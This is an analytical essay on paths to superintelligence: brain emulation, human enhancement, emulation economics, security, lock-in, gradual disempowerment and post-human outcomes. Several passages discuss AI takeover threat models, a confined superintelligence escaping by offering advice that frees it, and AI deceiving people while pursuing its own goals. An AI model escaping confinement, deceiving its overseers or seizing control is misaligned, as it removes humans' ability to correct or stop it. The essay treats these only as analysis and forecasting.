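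A team led by Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington then showed that a virtual fly's ability to walk is weak evidence that its brain has been emulated. They connected a virtual fly body to the wiring of a roundworm, which has about 300 neurons, and trained the system until it walked. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* quotes neuroscientists who suspect that a random network would do as well. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, accepted that the company's fly was not a full copy. The same problem affects the videos of fly brains playing computer games that spread in September 2026. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, found that in most of the demonstrations whose code he could inspect, the connectome did not control a full loop from the senses to movement. One fly had learned a single music track and could not play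 others.

A fair test of a fly emulation would compare it with a scrambled version of the same wiring, and check both against real flies in situations not used for training.

The largest models of the mouse brain are impressive as computing but do not copy any individual mouse's brain. The University of Electro-Communications (2025) and the Allen Institute, an American research organisation, simulated a whole mouse cortex of almost ten million neurons and 26 billion connections on the supercomputer Fugaku. They built it from databases of typical cells and connections, and the simulated activity is that of a brain at rest (Allen Institute, *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations*). The largest piece of mouse brain with a detailed wiring map is a cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the whole.

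| Brain | Neurons | Wiring mapped in detail | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 (brain only) | All | Whole brain, with no learning |
| Mouse | About 70 million | About 0.2% | Cortex only, with wiring inferred from databases |
| Human | About 86 billion | About a millionth | Whole brain at 1/120 of real speed, with guessed wiring |

The human brain model ran on 14,000 graphics processors at Fudan University in China in 2024. The researchers estimated its wiring from an MRI scan, which cannot show individual cells, and gave each neuron only a tenth to a fifth of the connections a real one has. Schons (2026) argues in *Building Brains on a Computer* that a true emulation also needs hormones and similar signals, certain cells other than neurons, and connections that change with experience. No existing model of any animal's brain has all of these.

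The missing learning rules may be harder to supply than the wiring. A model with fixed connections might behave plausibly for a few minutes, but it could not form memories. To find the rules, researchers would have to follow individual connections for hours or days, and the only microscopes with enough resolution kill the cells. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 essay, slightly wrong rules might leave an emulated person effectively drunk or insane, since small chemical changes from drugs or lost sleep already alter how people think.

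The roundworm is the sceptics' favourite example against brain emulation. Scientists published its wiring in 1986, and forty years later nobody has emulated it faithfully. Schons replies that a worm's neural activity is harder to record than its size suggests, because it twists as it crawls and its head swings too quickly for software to follow. That explains the delay, but a human brain is even harder to record, because surgeons cannot fill it with electrodes and light cannot reach most of its neurons.

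Schons thinks an accurate model of a fly or a young zebrafish could arrive in three to eight years. If that succeeds, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about a billion dollars and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic and allows ten more years for the mouse and 20 to 50 more for the human. His first human emulation would be a generic one that uses data from many brains and has nobody's memories, and a copy of a particular person would take longer.

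### Enhancing people

Enhancing people does not require a theory of how the brain works, because it starts with a working brain. Its main weakness is speed. If parents selected an embryo for high intelligence in 2027, their child would be a 25-year-old researcher in 2052, and a second generation would reach that age in about 2077. Implants could work faster, but the usual electrode devices record about 1,000 neurons at a time, or roughly one in 86 million. Such a device may let a paralysed person move a cursor, but that is a long way from making a healthy person much more intelligent.

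Small gains from enhancement could still matter, because machine intelligence would arrive sooner if a country's scientists became a little better at AI research. Enhancement is therefore more likely to affect when machine superintelligence arrives than to produce the first superintelligence.

### Methods that stop at human level

Chalmers pointed out that a method that reaches human-level intelligence may not be able to go further. He called a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level minds every day, but parents have no easy way to improve it to produce a superintelligent child. Machine learning looks extendible because engineers can use a larger model, more data or a better training method, and there is no apparent reason for these to stop working at human level.

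Improving brain emulation may not lead to intelligence beyond the human level. If one scan captures 99% of what matters about a person's brain and a better scan captures 99.9%, the better scan produces a more accurate copy of the same mind. To make that mind more intelligent, researchers would have to understand which changes to the brain would help, and they could copy a brain without knowing this. They could experiment more freely on an emulation than on a living person, since they could save a copy before each change and restore it if the change did harm. But most changes to a working brain do harm, and emulations might suffer in the experiments.

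Chalmers did not think this would save humanity from being overtaken. Once emulations existed, they could work on extendible methods, so human-level AI of one kind would lead to superhuman AI of another. The distinction still affects how long the takeoff would last. A trained system at human level could be improved again within months. If the first human-level AI were an emulation, progress might pause while people or emulations developed a different method.

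### The economics of copied minds

Even if emulations never became more intelligent than people, they could transform the economy because software is easy to copy. Robin Hanson worked out the consequences in his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, in which an "em" is an emulated person. A company that wants 10,000 good engineers must now find them and wait while they train, but with emulation it could train one emulated engineer and copy her 10,000 times in an afternoon.

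Hanson reasons that competition between copies of brain emulations, or ems, would push wages down to the cost of running them. If running an em costs $5 an hour and the going wage is $50, people can profit by making more copies, and will do so until the wage is close to $5. Unmodified humans could not live on that wage, so they would depend on investments, pensions or charity. Employers would copy the most productive workers, and Hanson expects most ems to descend from very few people, perhaps fewer than a thousand. He thinks a typical em would run about a thousand times as fast as a human, and that the economy might double in size every month or so, compared with about every 15 years today.

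None of this requires a mind better than a capable human's, but it does require cheap hardware. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* gives a central estimate of 20,000 top-end AI chips for one emulation, mainly because of the memory it needs. Running them would cost about $40,000 an hour. Signal delays between chips would limit the emulation to about five times human speed. At that speed, the equivalent of an hour of human work would cost $8,000, compared with $200 for a senior professional. If the price of computing halved every two years, the two would cost the same after about eleven years.

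Hanson's scenario therefore depends less on when emulation becomes possible than on what computers cost at that time. In Sandberg's model, if hardware is the last requirement to be met, a million dollars buys at most one emulation and sometimes only a thousandth of one. If neuroscience is last, chips have had years to get cheaper, and the same money often buys dozens or hundreds. An economy could adjust gradually in the first case, but in the second Hanson's scenario would arrive with little warning.

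Hanson's forecast also assumes that no better kind of worker is available. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that the chips needed for one emulation could instead run between 1,250 and 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. If those models can do the work, hardly anyone will pay for an emulated engineer. Hanson's reasoning about wages and copying would then apply to the models, which have no memories of a human life.

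### Comparing the pathways for security

The pathways differ most in the evidence they leave and in what a thief would have to take.

| | Machine intelligence | Emulation | Enhanced people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning signs | AI does more of its own research | A mouse emulation that learns | Large gains in trials; unusually able children |
| Inputs to watch | AI chips, electricity, data centres | Microscopes, tissue laboratories, storage, AI chips | Fertility clinics, gene editing, brain surgery |
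| Copying | Minutes to hours | Weeks at first | Impossible |
| Source of motives | Training | The person scanned | Upbringing and experience |
| Likely first holders | AI companies and the states that control them | A state or a very rich company | Clinics, states and the people themselves |

#### Warning

*Whole brain emulation*, a profile by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that emulation would be more predictable than other AI because researchers would almost certainly emulate a worm before a human. Sandberg's model supports this only if hardware is the last requirement to be met, in which case researchers would already have working mouse emulations and would be waiting for bigger computers. If neuroscience came last, the field might seem stuck for decades until one discovery made human emulation possible on existing computers. The shortage of data in 2025 makes this sudden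 arrival more likely than Sandberg's 35%.

There would probably still be some warning. A failed scan destroys the brain, so a team that later realised it had forgotten to record an important protein could not go back. A careful team would therefore practise on mice, and the clearest sign that a human emulation might follow would be an emulated mouse that learned its way around an unfamiliar maze. A video of an animal walking would be much weaker evidence.

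#### Inputs

Scanning a human brain would be hard to hide. With expansion microscopy and faster optics, it would take roughly 16,000 microscopes running for a year, and manufacturers now make only a few hundred research microscopes of this class annually. Between 1,000 and 2,000 people would have to process 1.2 million blocks of tissue. The raw images would fill about a zettabyte, or a billion one-terabyte drives, before compression. A team could attract less attention by using 1,600 microscopes for ten years, but a faster competitor would finish first.

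AI projects also need conspicuous buildings and a great deal of electricity, but thousands of data centres have ordinary commercial uses, so a satellite picture of one reveals little about what its owner is training. A purchase of 16,000 microscopes would be clearer evidence of a brain emulation project, because nobody has an ordinary reason to buy that many. Enhancement is the hardest to monitor, because a programme to select embryos could look exactly like a fertility clinic.

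#### Theft

The largest AI models in late 2025 had around a trillion parameters, which take up about two terabytes at two bytes each. A thief with a ten-gigabit-per-second connection could copy such a model in 27 minutes and then run it on a rack or two of chips. A brain emulation might need four petabytes, which would take 37 days to copy over the same connection, and the thief would need thousands of chips to run it at human speed. Early emulations would therefore be safer from criminals and small groups than AI models are, but a state with its own data centres could still use a stolen one. This protection would weaken as chips improved and engineers learned to compress the files.

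Nobody can copy an enhanced person, but a rival can recruit, blackmail or kidnap one. The enhancement technique can also leak, but a rival that obtained it would still have to wait for the children it enhanced to grow up.

#### Motives

Some people hope that an emulation would be safer than a trained AI, mainly because it would probably inherit the motives of the person it came from, whereas engineers cannot yet reliably check a trained AI's motives. A government could choose to emulate someone whose conduct it had observed for thirty years. But 80,000 Hours points out that humans can be selfish and cruel, and that a person's motives might not survive in such a strange environment. No vetting has tested how a loyal officer would behave as one of 10,000 copies, without a body and with someone else able to switch the copy off.

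Copying brain emulations adds another danger, because the copies would probably share the same weaknesses. If one guard in a thousand would accept a certain bribe, a building with ten different guards is fairly secure. If all ten are copies of one person, they will probably all refuse or all accept. The same danger applies to trained models but not to enhanced people, although enhanced people still have the usual reasons to betray an employer.

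#### Control

If the first human emulation cost tens of billions of dollars, a dozen or so governments and the largest technology companies could afford it. They would also need chips to run it. The estimated 40 million top-end AI chips in the world at the end of 2026 could run only 2,000 emulations, even if they ran nothing else. The companies that already own most of those chips are building machine intelligence, so they would probably control emulation too if it arrived soon. Enhanced people would be harder for any institution to control because they could resign.

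### Whether computers can be secured

In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue that computer security determines whether a government could make emulation less dangerous by keeping the research secret. Emulations need processors to run on, so the supply of processor time limits their number. If the owners of computers can protect them, emulations can multiply only as fast as somebody is willing to pay for processor time. If attackers can easily steal it, one group could seize computers around the world and fill them with copies of its own members. Rival states would then fear a sudden change in the balance of power, which Eckersley and Sandberg expect would destabilise relations between them.

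Whether open research on brain emulation helps depends on how secure computers are. Open research lets many groups build emulations at about the same time, so no group gets far ahead, and it lets outsiders look for mistakes. But if computers are insecure, it also gives the method to anyone who can break into a data centre. Eckersley and Sandberg thought computers could probably be made secure enough, and they tentatively favoured open research and free software.

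They also concluded that emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. The estimate of 20,000 chips per emulation supports this conclusion. An attacker who took over a million home computers today could not run even one emulated person at a useful speed, because the machines would spend nearly all their time waiting for signals from one another. Theft becomes a serious danger only once an emulation fits on a few machines. More tentatively, they thought it might be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, since many scans would then be ready when emulation became possible, and there would be many first emulations.

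The argument for openness is weaker for machine intelligence. A leading AI model already runs on a few machines, so whoever steals its file can use it immediately. An official who accepts Eckersley and Sandberg's reasoning could therefore support both open research on brain scanning and strict secrecy for AI models.

### Whether emulation research would speed up AI

Some people who would welcome a finished brain emulation still oppose the research that leads to one. They argue that researchers will understand parts of the brain long before they can copy a whole one, and that AI companies will use this partial knowledge. Neuroscientists might discover how the cortex learns from a few examples while still decades away from reproducing a person's memories. A company could then build that learning rule into an AI with no human motives. On this view, emulation research does harm until it succeeds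 completely, and most programmes will stop before then.

Using machine learning to fill gaps in a brain emulation could make this worse. If researchers cannot measure how a type of neuron behaves, they can train an artificial neural network to replace it. Each replacement makes the emulation more useful but less human. The finished emulation might behave like the original for half a minute before diverging.

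80,000 Hours warns that emulation could also lead to two dangerous transitions. People would first have to cope with emulations and later with a more capable AI, which emulations might help to build.

One reply to the worry that brain emulation research would speed up AGI is that most of the work does not reveal how the brain learns. A wiring map of a mouse brain shows where the connections are but not how they change. Governments could therefore fund scanning and hold back research on learning rules, although a finished emulation would need both. Another reply is that emulation research is too small to matter. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that spending $100 million on it would bring AGI forward by about a day, because neuroscience now contributes little to AI. The estimate is a rough calculation from an appendix written mostly by an AI model, but it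 would have to be wrong by a factor of hundreds to change the conclusion.

The reply about size does not apply to a crash programme. A government that spent as much on emulation as companies now spend on AI would hire many of the same people and might learn far more about the brain. The objection is therefore weak against today's research, on which fewer than 500 people work directly, but strong against a crash programme, the only kind of project that might overtake machine intelligence.

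### Which pathway can still come first

A pathway other than AGI can come first only if its remaining steps can be finished before AGI arrives. To test this, an analyst lists those steps and marks the ones that money cannot speed up, such as growing neurons in a dish for one to three months or waiting for a child to grow up. Adding up the shortest plausible times for the steps that must happen in sequence gives the earliest date the pathway could be completed. The analyst then compares that date with the full range of AGI forecasts, not only the median.

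For emulation, the result depends heavily on which forecast of AGI the analyst uses. The next table combines Sandberg's dates with those of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, whose chance of AGI rises from 20% by 2039 to 80% by 2099. It treats the forecasts as independent and estimates the chance of AGI near the middle of each period:

| Period | Emulation arrives, if it ever does | AGI has not arrived | Both |
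|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2040 | 2% | 81% | 2% |
| 2040–2052 | 23% | 66% | 15% |
| 2053–2063 | 25% | 49% | 12% |
| 2064–2079 | 25% | 36% | 9% |
| 2080 or later | 25% | 25% | 6% |

The last column adds up to 44%. A fifth of Sandberg's futures never produced an emulation, so the chance that emulation comes first falls to about 35%.

That figure is almost certainly too high. Sandberg's dates are guesses from 2014, and Schons's newer estimate gives a date in the late 2040s only if everything goes well, and only for a generic brain. AI could also take over neuroscience research years before it met the panel's strict definition of AGI, and anything it then helped build would be a product of machine intelligence. The forecasts are also not independent, since the same cheap chips would help both AI and brain emulation.

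If AGI arrives on the AI Futures Project's much earlier dates, emulation has practically no chance of coming first, because by 2028 researchers may not have fully emulated even a fly brain. Emulation would then have to wait for AI's help. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that emulation would arrive at least six months after AGI, and probably more than a year after, because researchers would still have to grow neurons, test the method on mice and scan a human brain.

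Enhancement fails the test on nearly any forecast. There is a fair chance that embryos enhanced in 2027 would grow up before AGI arrived on the panel's forecast. But they would be talented people well short of superintelligence, and their children would not start work until the late 2070s.

A long, enforced halt to AI development could change the order, because it would delay AGI without adding any steps to emulation. If governments agree on such a halt, an analyst should repeat the test and check whether the halt also covers AI that traces neurons, which any emulation project would need.

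## Describing a post-human civilisation

An analyst who knows the pathway to superintelligence cannot infer from it how people would live afterwards. A state could use the same AI to run fair elections or to abolish them. Analysts therefore need to describe the outcome separately, but Vinge thought nobody could.

### Whether anyone can predict it

Vinge wrote that science-fiction authors had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". Earlier authors could set their strangest inventions millions of years ahead, but careful extrapolation now led to something unknowable within decades. He argued that people can test ideas in their heads, often thousands of times faster than natural selection can test changes on living creatures. Minds that did this much faster still would be as different from people as people are from the lower animals. On this view, people can no more foresee what a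 superintelligence will do than a goldfish can foresee what its owner will do next year.

He also expected the new minds to upset basic concepts. They might copy parts of themselves, merge with one another, or grow and shrink to suit a problem. He thought ideas of good and evil assume separate, unchanging minds that exchange little information.

Robin Hanson, one of several writers who replied to Vinge in 1998, argued that a goldfish fails to understand people because it cannot think abstractly. People can, and groups of people already run systems that no single member understands. He thought the growing range of possibilities would make the future harder to predict, but not impossible. His reply shows that people might understand a post-human world if somebody explained it to them, which is easier than forecasting it.

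The physicist Michael Nielsen pointed out that forecasting only requires judging some futures more likely than others. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody knew the result for certain, but the evidence strongly favoured Bill Clinton over Bob Dole.

Physics rules out some futures. If nothing can travel faster than light, a ruler on Earth, however intelligent, would wait more than eight years for an answer from the nearest star. People can also discover new limits before any superintelligence exists. In Nielsen's example, physicists proved in 1982 that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using principles they had known since the 1920s.

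Growth on Earth would also have limits. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) points out that if fusion plants produced half as much power as the sunlight falling on Earth, their heat would warm the planet by tens of degrees. A civilisation that kept growing would have to move its industry into space, limit its use of energy or live with the heat.

Competition is another constraint. *The Transhuman Security Dilemma* (McIntosh, 2010) applies an old idea from international relations to enhanced people and machines. When one state arms to defend itself, its neighbours cannot be sure of its intentions, so they arm too, and everybody may end up less safe. McIntosh expects such rivalries to continue whatever form our descendants take, but this assumes that there will still be rivals. In the same 1998 exchange, Yudkowsky asked whether superintelligent agents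 would have conflicting goals, or whether there would even be more than one agent.

Starting conditions may constrain the outcome most. Nick Bostrom argued that people will either build the first superintelligences or become them, so the values of the people involved are evidence about what comes next. If someone built a superintelligence whose only goal was to make park benches, one could predict that it would make a great many. Knowing the goal would not let anyone predict every detail, since nobody knows, for example, which arrangement of matter would produce the most pleasure. Vinge also thought the future was not completely unpredictable, writing that people are free to set the initial conditions and can make some outcomes less hostile than others. If it were completely unpredictable, no way of building superintelligence would be safer than any other.

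Vinge's claim therefore fails in its strong form, but a weaker version is sound, because some broad outcomes can be predicted even when the details cannot. A beginner playing chess against a grandmaster can predict who will win, but not the moves. Similarly, an analyst can say something about who would rule a post-human world but almost nothing about its music. Nielsen doubted that anyone could say much even about political and economic institutions, so a description should set out possibilities, with rough probabilities where there is evidence for them.

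### Four questions about an outcome

An analyst can describe any proposed outcome by answering four questions separately.

1. **Who holds power?** It helps to imagine a disagreement, such as whether to switch off a large data centre, and ask who would get their way. A parliament that passes whatever its AI advisers draft, because no member can follow the reasoning, has very little power.
2. **Which kinds of mind exist?** The answer should list unmodified humans, enhanced humans, emulations and AI systems, with rough numbers. It should also cover what the minds are for. Vinge imagined human-level minds working as components of larger ones, with a devotion to one task that would put a person in a mental hospital today.
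3. **What becomes of unmodified humans?** The answer should cover how many there are, how well they live, how free they are and whether they agreed to the change. Chalmers lists four possible places for humans in such a world: extinction, isolation from the superior minds, life among them as inferiors, and integration, in which people become superintelligent themselves. People who integrate are no longer unmodified, so they belong under the second question.
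4. **Can anyone change the arrangement later?** The answer should name who could change it, by what means, and how likely this is within a stated period.

If the author of a claim gives no answer to one of these questions, the analyst writes "open".

Bostrom's term "singleton" concerns power and specifies almost nothing else about a civilisation. He defines a singleton, in words Zweibelson quotes, as "some form of agency that can solve all major global coordination problems". It could be a democracy, a tyranny, a dominant AI or a set of worldwide rules with effective enforcement. Zweibelson takes it to mean total control over every aspect of society, but the definition does not require this. A world council that could prevent wars and enforce a ban on biological weapons might qualify even if it left schools and taxes to national governments.

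The table includes six of the dozen possible futures that the physicist Max Tegmark describes in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*. It also includes a scenario from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which argues that humans will slowly lose influence if AI replaces them throughout society, even if it never attacks them.

| Outcome | Who holds power | Kinds of mind | Unmodified humans | Can anyone change it later? |
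|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's singleton | One body without a rival | Open | Open | Only if that body permits it or breaks down |
| Hanson's competing emulations | Many rival organisations | Mostly copies of a few people | Live on investments, pensions or charity | Competition keeps changing it, but nobody steers |
| Tegmark's libertarian utopia | Property owners, above all machines | Humans, cyborgs, emulations, AIs | Keep their own land | Open; humans rely on machines to respect property |
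| Tegmark's benevolent dictator | One AI | Humans and an AI | Live well under strict rules | Humans cannot |
| Tegmark's zookeeper | One AI | Humans and an AI | A few survive, unhappily | Humans cannot |
| Tegmark's enslaved god | The people who confine an AI | Humans and an AI | Depends on those people | Yes, and the AI might escape |
| Tegmark's descendants | AIs | Eventually only AIs | Die out gradually and with approval | Humans cannot once they are gone |
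| Tegmark's conquerors | AIs | Only AIs | Killed | Humans cannot |
| Gradual disempowerment | AI-run firms and states, with no single ruler | Humans and AIs | Range from rich but powerless to destitute | Probably not |

The benevolent dictator and zookeeper scenarios differ in only one column, how the AI treats people. In both, a single AI rules people who cannot remove it, so a slight shift in its goals could turn one world into the other without any change of government. Many people would call the benevolent dictator's world a utopia, and they might say the same of the libertarian one, although power there is spread among many owners. The word "utopia" describes how pleasant life is without specifying who has the power to make it worse.

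"Extinction" also covers several outcomes. In the descendants scenario, humans have fewer children until they disappear, and they regard the machines as worthy heirs. In the conquerors scenario, the machines kill all humans. A nuclear war that left no minds of any kind would be extinction too. People who care only about whether humans continue will rank all three equally, but those who care about consent, or about whether anyone remains to enjoy the future, will not.

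The enslaved god scenario is a borderline case of post-human civilisation, since the most capable mind is a machine but humans hold the power. Its stability depends on keeping the machine confined. Vinge doubted that confinement could work against a mind that ran a million times as fast as its guards. Such a mind could do five years of thinking in under three minutes, and could devise helpful advice that would also set it free. Chalmers agrees that a superintelligence in contact with people would get out if it wanted to, but thinks confinement is more likely to work on earlier, weaker systems.

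MacAskill and Moorhouse criticise the view, held by many people who expect superintelligence, that everything depends on alignment, meaning whether AI does what people intend. On this view, humanity permanently loses power if alignment fails, and AI solves the remaining problems if it succeeds. But a robot army that perfectly obeyed a dictator would be aligned in this sense and still be a disaster for almost everyone. Even dictators now depend on soldiers and officials who might desert, and such an army would remove that check.

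### How a lead could become decisive

A singleton could arise by agreement, or because one group gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for it to overpower all rivals. Even a short lead could grow quickly if AI speeds up its own development.

Suppose a rival is three months behind when the leader starts progressing ten times as fast, and the rival continues at today's pace. Three months later, the rival reaches the point where the leader accelerated, but the leader has since made progress that would have taken 30 months at today's pace. That is about the gap between the models of June 2024 and those of December 2026, which can prove famous theorems.

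The result depends on what the rival does in those three months:

| What the rival does | Gap after three months, measured at today's pace |
|---|---|
| Continues at today's pace | 30 months |
| Speeds up tenfold when the leader does | 3 months |
| Copies or steals the leader's newest model at the end | None |

If the rival speeds up at the same moment as the leader, it needs only nine days to reach the leader's present position. If it speeds up only after reaching the level at which the leader sped up, the gap stops growing but remains at 30 months' worth of progress. Stealing the leader's model closes the gap at once if the thief has enough chips to run it, but the gap may reopen if the thief cannot match the leader's next advance.

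A lead can also grow when everyone is on the same path, if the growth rate keeps rising. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a toy model in which an economy's size after t periods is e^(t²). If one group is a single period ahead of another, its economy is e^(2t+1) times as large. The ratio is about 2.7 at the start, 20 after one period and 150 after two. With ordinary exponential growth, e^t, it would stay at about 2.7.

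None of this shows that the leader could overpower anyone. In his reply to Vinge, Anders Sandberg set out what a technology would need in order to give its first owner control over everybody else. Other technologies, including simple methods such as hiding and infiltration, would have to be unable to stop it. The owner would have to be far enough ahead to prevent rivals from developing anything similar, able to detect their attempts, and willing to use the technology despite the risk of desperate, even irrational, counterattacks. Nuclear weapons did not meet this standard. For four years only the United States had them, but it could not stop the Soviet Union from building its own.

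A group with superior software must still turn it into superior force, and even a brilliant military plan cannot destroy a submarine that nobody can find. Max More, who also replied to Vinge, argued that a superintelligence would need money and other people's cooperation, so it would mostly have to work at the pace of slower organisations. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect robots that build factories to weaken this objection. But they estimate that building a new power plant or high-tech factory today takes roughly one to three years, which gives a rival many chances to steal or copy a model. A brief lead in software is therefore most dangerous if its holder can do the damage through computers alone or already has an industrial base.

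The leader might be able to dominate its rivals without attacking them. Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, so the first company or state to build a self-expanding industry in space could become far richer than everyone on Earth combined. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this with Russia, which expanded its territory fiftyfold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because it had better weapons than its neighbours, and remains powerful largely because of that land. Unlike the land Russia took, the asteroids are uninhabited, so the leader could expand there without making its rivals poorer.

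### Losing influence without a takeover

Humans could also lose power without anyone gaining a decisive advantage. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. Workers receive about 60% of American national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Firms make what people want because people have wages to spend. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so they have reason to educate citizens and listen to them. Even destructive ideologies have needed living believers to spread them, and the communities they ruined have tended to lose out to others.

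AI could end the dependence of firms, governments and ideologies on people, one decision at a time. A firm that replaces its managers with faster and cheaper AI takes customers from a firm that does not. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI companies has less reason to fear its voters. AI systems could sustain a harmful ideology even if it ruined every human who believed it. All this could happen without any AI plotting against people, and each replacement may look sensible to the person who makes it.

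Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose an economy grows from 100 units, all of it human income, to 10,000 units, of which humans receive 200. They are twice as rich but receive only 2% of income, so most production serves other purposes. This is relative disempowerment. If AI firms then bid up the price of land and energy until food and housing cost four times as much, people can afford only half of what they could before the economy grew. If prices keep rising, people may be unable to feed themselves even though official statistics show a prosperous economy. This absolute disempowerment could end in extinction.

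Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might be unable to stop a gradual loss of human influence even if they noticed it, because each system they might use to resist would be under pressure from the others. Voters could ask the state to protect their wages, but by then AI companies would have more money for lobbying, and AI would write much of what the voters read. A single country that resisted would also risk falling behind its neighbours.

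*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that technology will progress without interruption while humans gradually lose power. Mass unemployment could disrupt that progress by bringing strikes, riots or a government elected to shut down data centres, and chip factories need stable politics and trade. The objection is strongest for the early stages, when AI companies still need human workers and police officers, and much weaker once robots do both jobs.

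Another objection is that people would still own the machines and could give them orders. Kulveit and colleagues accept that investments and government payments might keep people comfortable, but doubt that owners could supervise such fast and complicated work. Owners who insisted on checking every decision would lose money to those who did not. This argument depends on competition, so it would not hold if governments could make every company in the world keep humans in charge, because no company would then be at a disadvantage. A singleton could enforce such a rule, so the best way to prevent gradual disempowerment would also concentrate power in one place.

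### Which outcomes count as survival

People can agree on every fact about a future and still disagree about whether humanity survived it. Suppose everyone alive has their brain scanned, the scan destroys the brain, and ten billion emulations then live pleasant lives in a virtual world. Whether this is a triumph or the worst disaster in history depends on whether an emulation is conscious, meaning that it has experiences at all, and whether it is the same person as the original. Chalmers treats these as separate questions.

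| View of emulations | What happened to the ten billion people |
|---|---|
| They are not conscious | Everyone died, and nobody is there to enjoy the virtual world |
| They are conscious but are different people | Everyone died, and ten billion new people took their place |
| They are conscious and are the same people | Everyone survived |

Chalmers contrasts biological theories of consciousness, which hold that only living tissue can have experiences, with functionalist theories, which hold that the right organisation is enough whatever the material. He leans towards functionalism and supports it with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a woman's neurons one at a time with chips that behave exactly as the neurons did. She acts and speaks normally throughout. If the final system has no experiences, they must have vanished either suddenly or gradually. It seems absurd that replacing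 a single neuron could end them. But if they faded gradually, at some point she would be seeing in black and white while sincerely describing a red sunset. Chalmers concludes that her consciousness most likely remains intact.

The argument is persuasive but not conclusive. It depends on the assumption that a chip can reproduce every relevant function of a neuron, and Chalmers admits that it is logically possible for the replacement to turn people into unconscious copies without anyone noticing. No instrument can detect consciousness directly, so an experiment would not settle the question.

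A conscious emulation might still be a different person from the original. Chalmers imagines a scan that leaves the original man, Dave, unharmed. Most people would regard the emulation as a copy. If the emulation is not Dave while Dave is alive, it is hard to see how killing Dave would turn it into him, which suggests that destructive scanning kills the person scanned.

Gradual replacement suggests the opposite. If surgeons replaced 1% of Dave's brain each month, it would be strange to say that he died in any particular month, so he seems to survive all hundred. It is also hard to see why he would die if they did the same work in hours or minutes. Chalmers finds both arguments forceful. He leans towards thinking that people would survive destructive scanning, but says he would hesitate to try it.

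When about a thousand philosophers answered a survey question in 2020, 54% accepted or leaned towards the view that replacing a brain with a digital emulation is death, and 27% thought that the person survives. A government that told its citizens they would live on as emulations would be relying on a minority view. The analyst should first record the physical facts, then state whether the person survives under each view, as in the table above.

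AI systems that were never human raise the question of moral status, or whether a being's interests matter for its own sake. If the machines in Tegmark's descendants scenario have no experiences, the humans who proudly made way for them will have left no conscious successors. In the 2020 survey, 39% of philosophers who answered thought some future AI systems would be conscious, while 27% rejected this.

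What AI systems say about their own feelings will be poor evidence of whether they have any, because companies have reasons to shape those statements whatever the truth is. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect companies to build companions that act as if they had feelings, because customers will want them. Companies also have a reason to train AI to deny having feelings, or to say that it enjoys serving, because then nobody will demand that it be paid.

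Mistakes about whether AI systems can suffer could do enormous harm. If they can, a society might mistreat billions of them, as factory farms mistreat chickens. If they cannot, giving them property and votes would take resources and power from people for nobody's benefit. Even a correct answer would leave difficult problems. If each digital mind had one vote, an emulation in a country of ten million voters could win every election by making eleven million copies of itself. Lawyers would also have to decide whether deleting one of those copies was murder if a backup from the night before still existed.

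These decisions also affect who holds power. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that giving AI systems freedom might reduce their reasons to deceive people, since they could pursue their goals openly. It would also put them in a stronger position if they later tried to take control.

### Lock-in

The fourth outcome question matters more if an early choice could last for a very long time. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that superintelligence would make such lock-in possible. Regimes today change partly because their supporters lose faith, retire and die. A regime run by AI could store one perfectly loyal model and keep replacing its officials and soldiers with copies of it. It could also use AI to watch every citizen for signs of dissent. With advances in neuroscience, believers might even alter their own brains, and then their children's, so that they could never change their minds.

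Lock-in could happen without a tyrant. Two countries might build AI systems to enforce a treaty between them, and the systems could keep enforcing it after both sides regretted it. A world government might write a constitution that lasted because no foreign power could defeat the government. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that star systems would be easier to defend than to attack, since an attacker would have to cross enormous distances and a cloud of dust could destroy a ship arriving at close to the speed of light. The first settlers might therefore keep whatever they claimed.

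MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that people should prepare for some of these decisions now. A future superintelligence might give better advice on dividing the solar system, but that advice would be of little use if one company had already taken most of the solar system.

One reason to doubt that anything would last forever is that small risks add up over long periods. A regime with a 1% chance of collapsing each year has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting a thousand years. For a 90% chance, the annual risk would have to fall to about 0.01%, and no government has a record long enough to show that this is possible. MacAskill and Moorhouse would reply that AI removes the usual causes of collapse, such as succession crises and disloyal generals. But AI would also introduce a new one, because soldiers copied from one model would all share its flaws.

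Exact copying may not preserve a regime's values either. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a stored AI model to a constitution or a scripture, which people can copy unchanged for centuries. But religions with unchanged scriptures have split many times over what the words mean. A stored model would interpret its instructions consistently in familiar situations, but new technology would keep producing unfamiliar ones. Updating the model to deal with them might change its values, but without updates the regime's officials would become less and less competent.

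The seriousness of this problem depends on whether a mind can grow without changing its goals. Bostrom argued in 1998 that a superintelligence would not change its most fundamental values. He thought the tendency to rebel in favour of a worthier goal was at most a law of human psychology, which a superintelligence need not share. Vinge thought that a mind that lived for thousands of years would have to keep growing or end up repeating itself, and that it would eventually feel little kinship with its former self. They may both be right, since Vinge was thinking mainly of people who become immortal and Bostrom of machines with a chosen goal. If so, lock-in would be more likely under a machine with fixed goals than under a dynasty of enhanced humans.

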